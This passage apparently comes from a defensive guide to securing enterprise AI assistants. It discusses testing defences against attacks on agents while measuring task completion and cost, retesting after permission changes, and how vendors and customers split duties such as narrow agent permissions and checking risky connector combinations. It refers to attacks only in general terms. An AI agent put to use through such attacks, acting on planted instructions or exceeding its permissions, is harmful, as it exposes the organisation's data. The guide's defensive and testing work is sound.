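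Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring usefulness alongside security. Testers would record how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much time and expense the defence adds. Without the last three measurements, a company might approve a repair that staff will soon switch off.

The company should keep these tests and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a connector or an agent's permissions. A new permission can make unchanged code unsafe, as it did with Hardy's compiler.

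### What the vendor and the customer each have to do

A vendor is responsible for what only it can change. It has to keep customers' data apart, check permissions in its own code, limit its access tokens, and control which outside addresses its product can contact. Its default settings should be safe for customers who never change them. After an incident, it should tell customers when the flaw began and ended, which data it exposed, what the repair changed, and how the vendor tested the repair.

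The customer decides what the assistant can reach, because no vendor can tell whether a particular salary file should be readable by the whole company. The customer has to correct the permissions on folders that are open to everyone, choose which connectors to allow, give each agent an account with narrow permissions, and remove unused accounts. It also has to revoke keys it created and replace any passwords that staff have pasted into tickets.

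Some duties don't clearly belong to either the vendor or the customer. A vendor may supply an agent that can edit any record, and a customer may connect it to a public form without considering the combined risk. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three properties they have, so that software could warn about or block a connection that gives an agent all three. Until products do this, the customer has to check for that combination whenever it adds a connector, and the vendor has to document what its agents can do clearly enough for the customer to recognize the risk.

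Customers can't inspect a hosted assistant's code, and testing it without permission may break the vendor's terms. The contract should therefore allow customers to test the assistant in a separate tenant with invented data, and require the vendor to tell them when it changes the model so they can repeat the tests.
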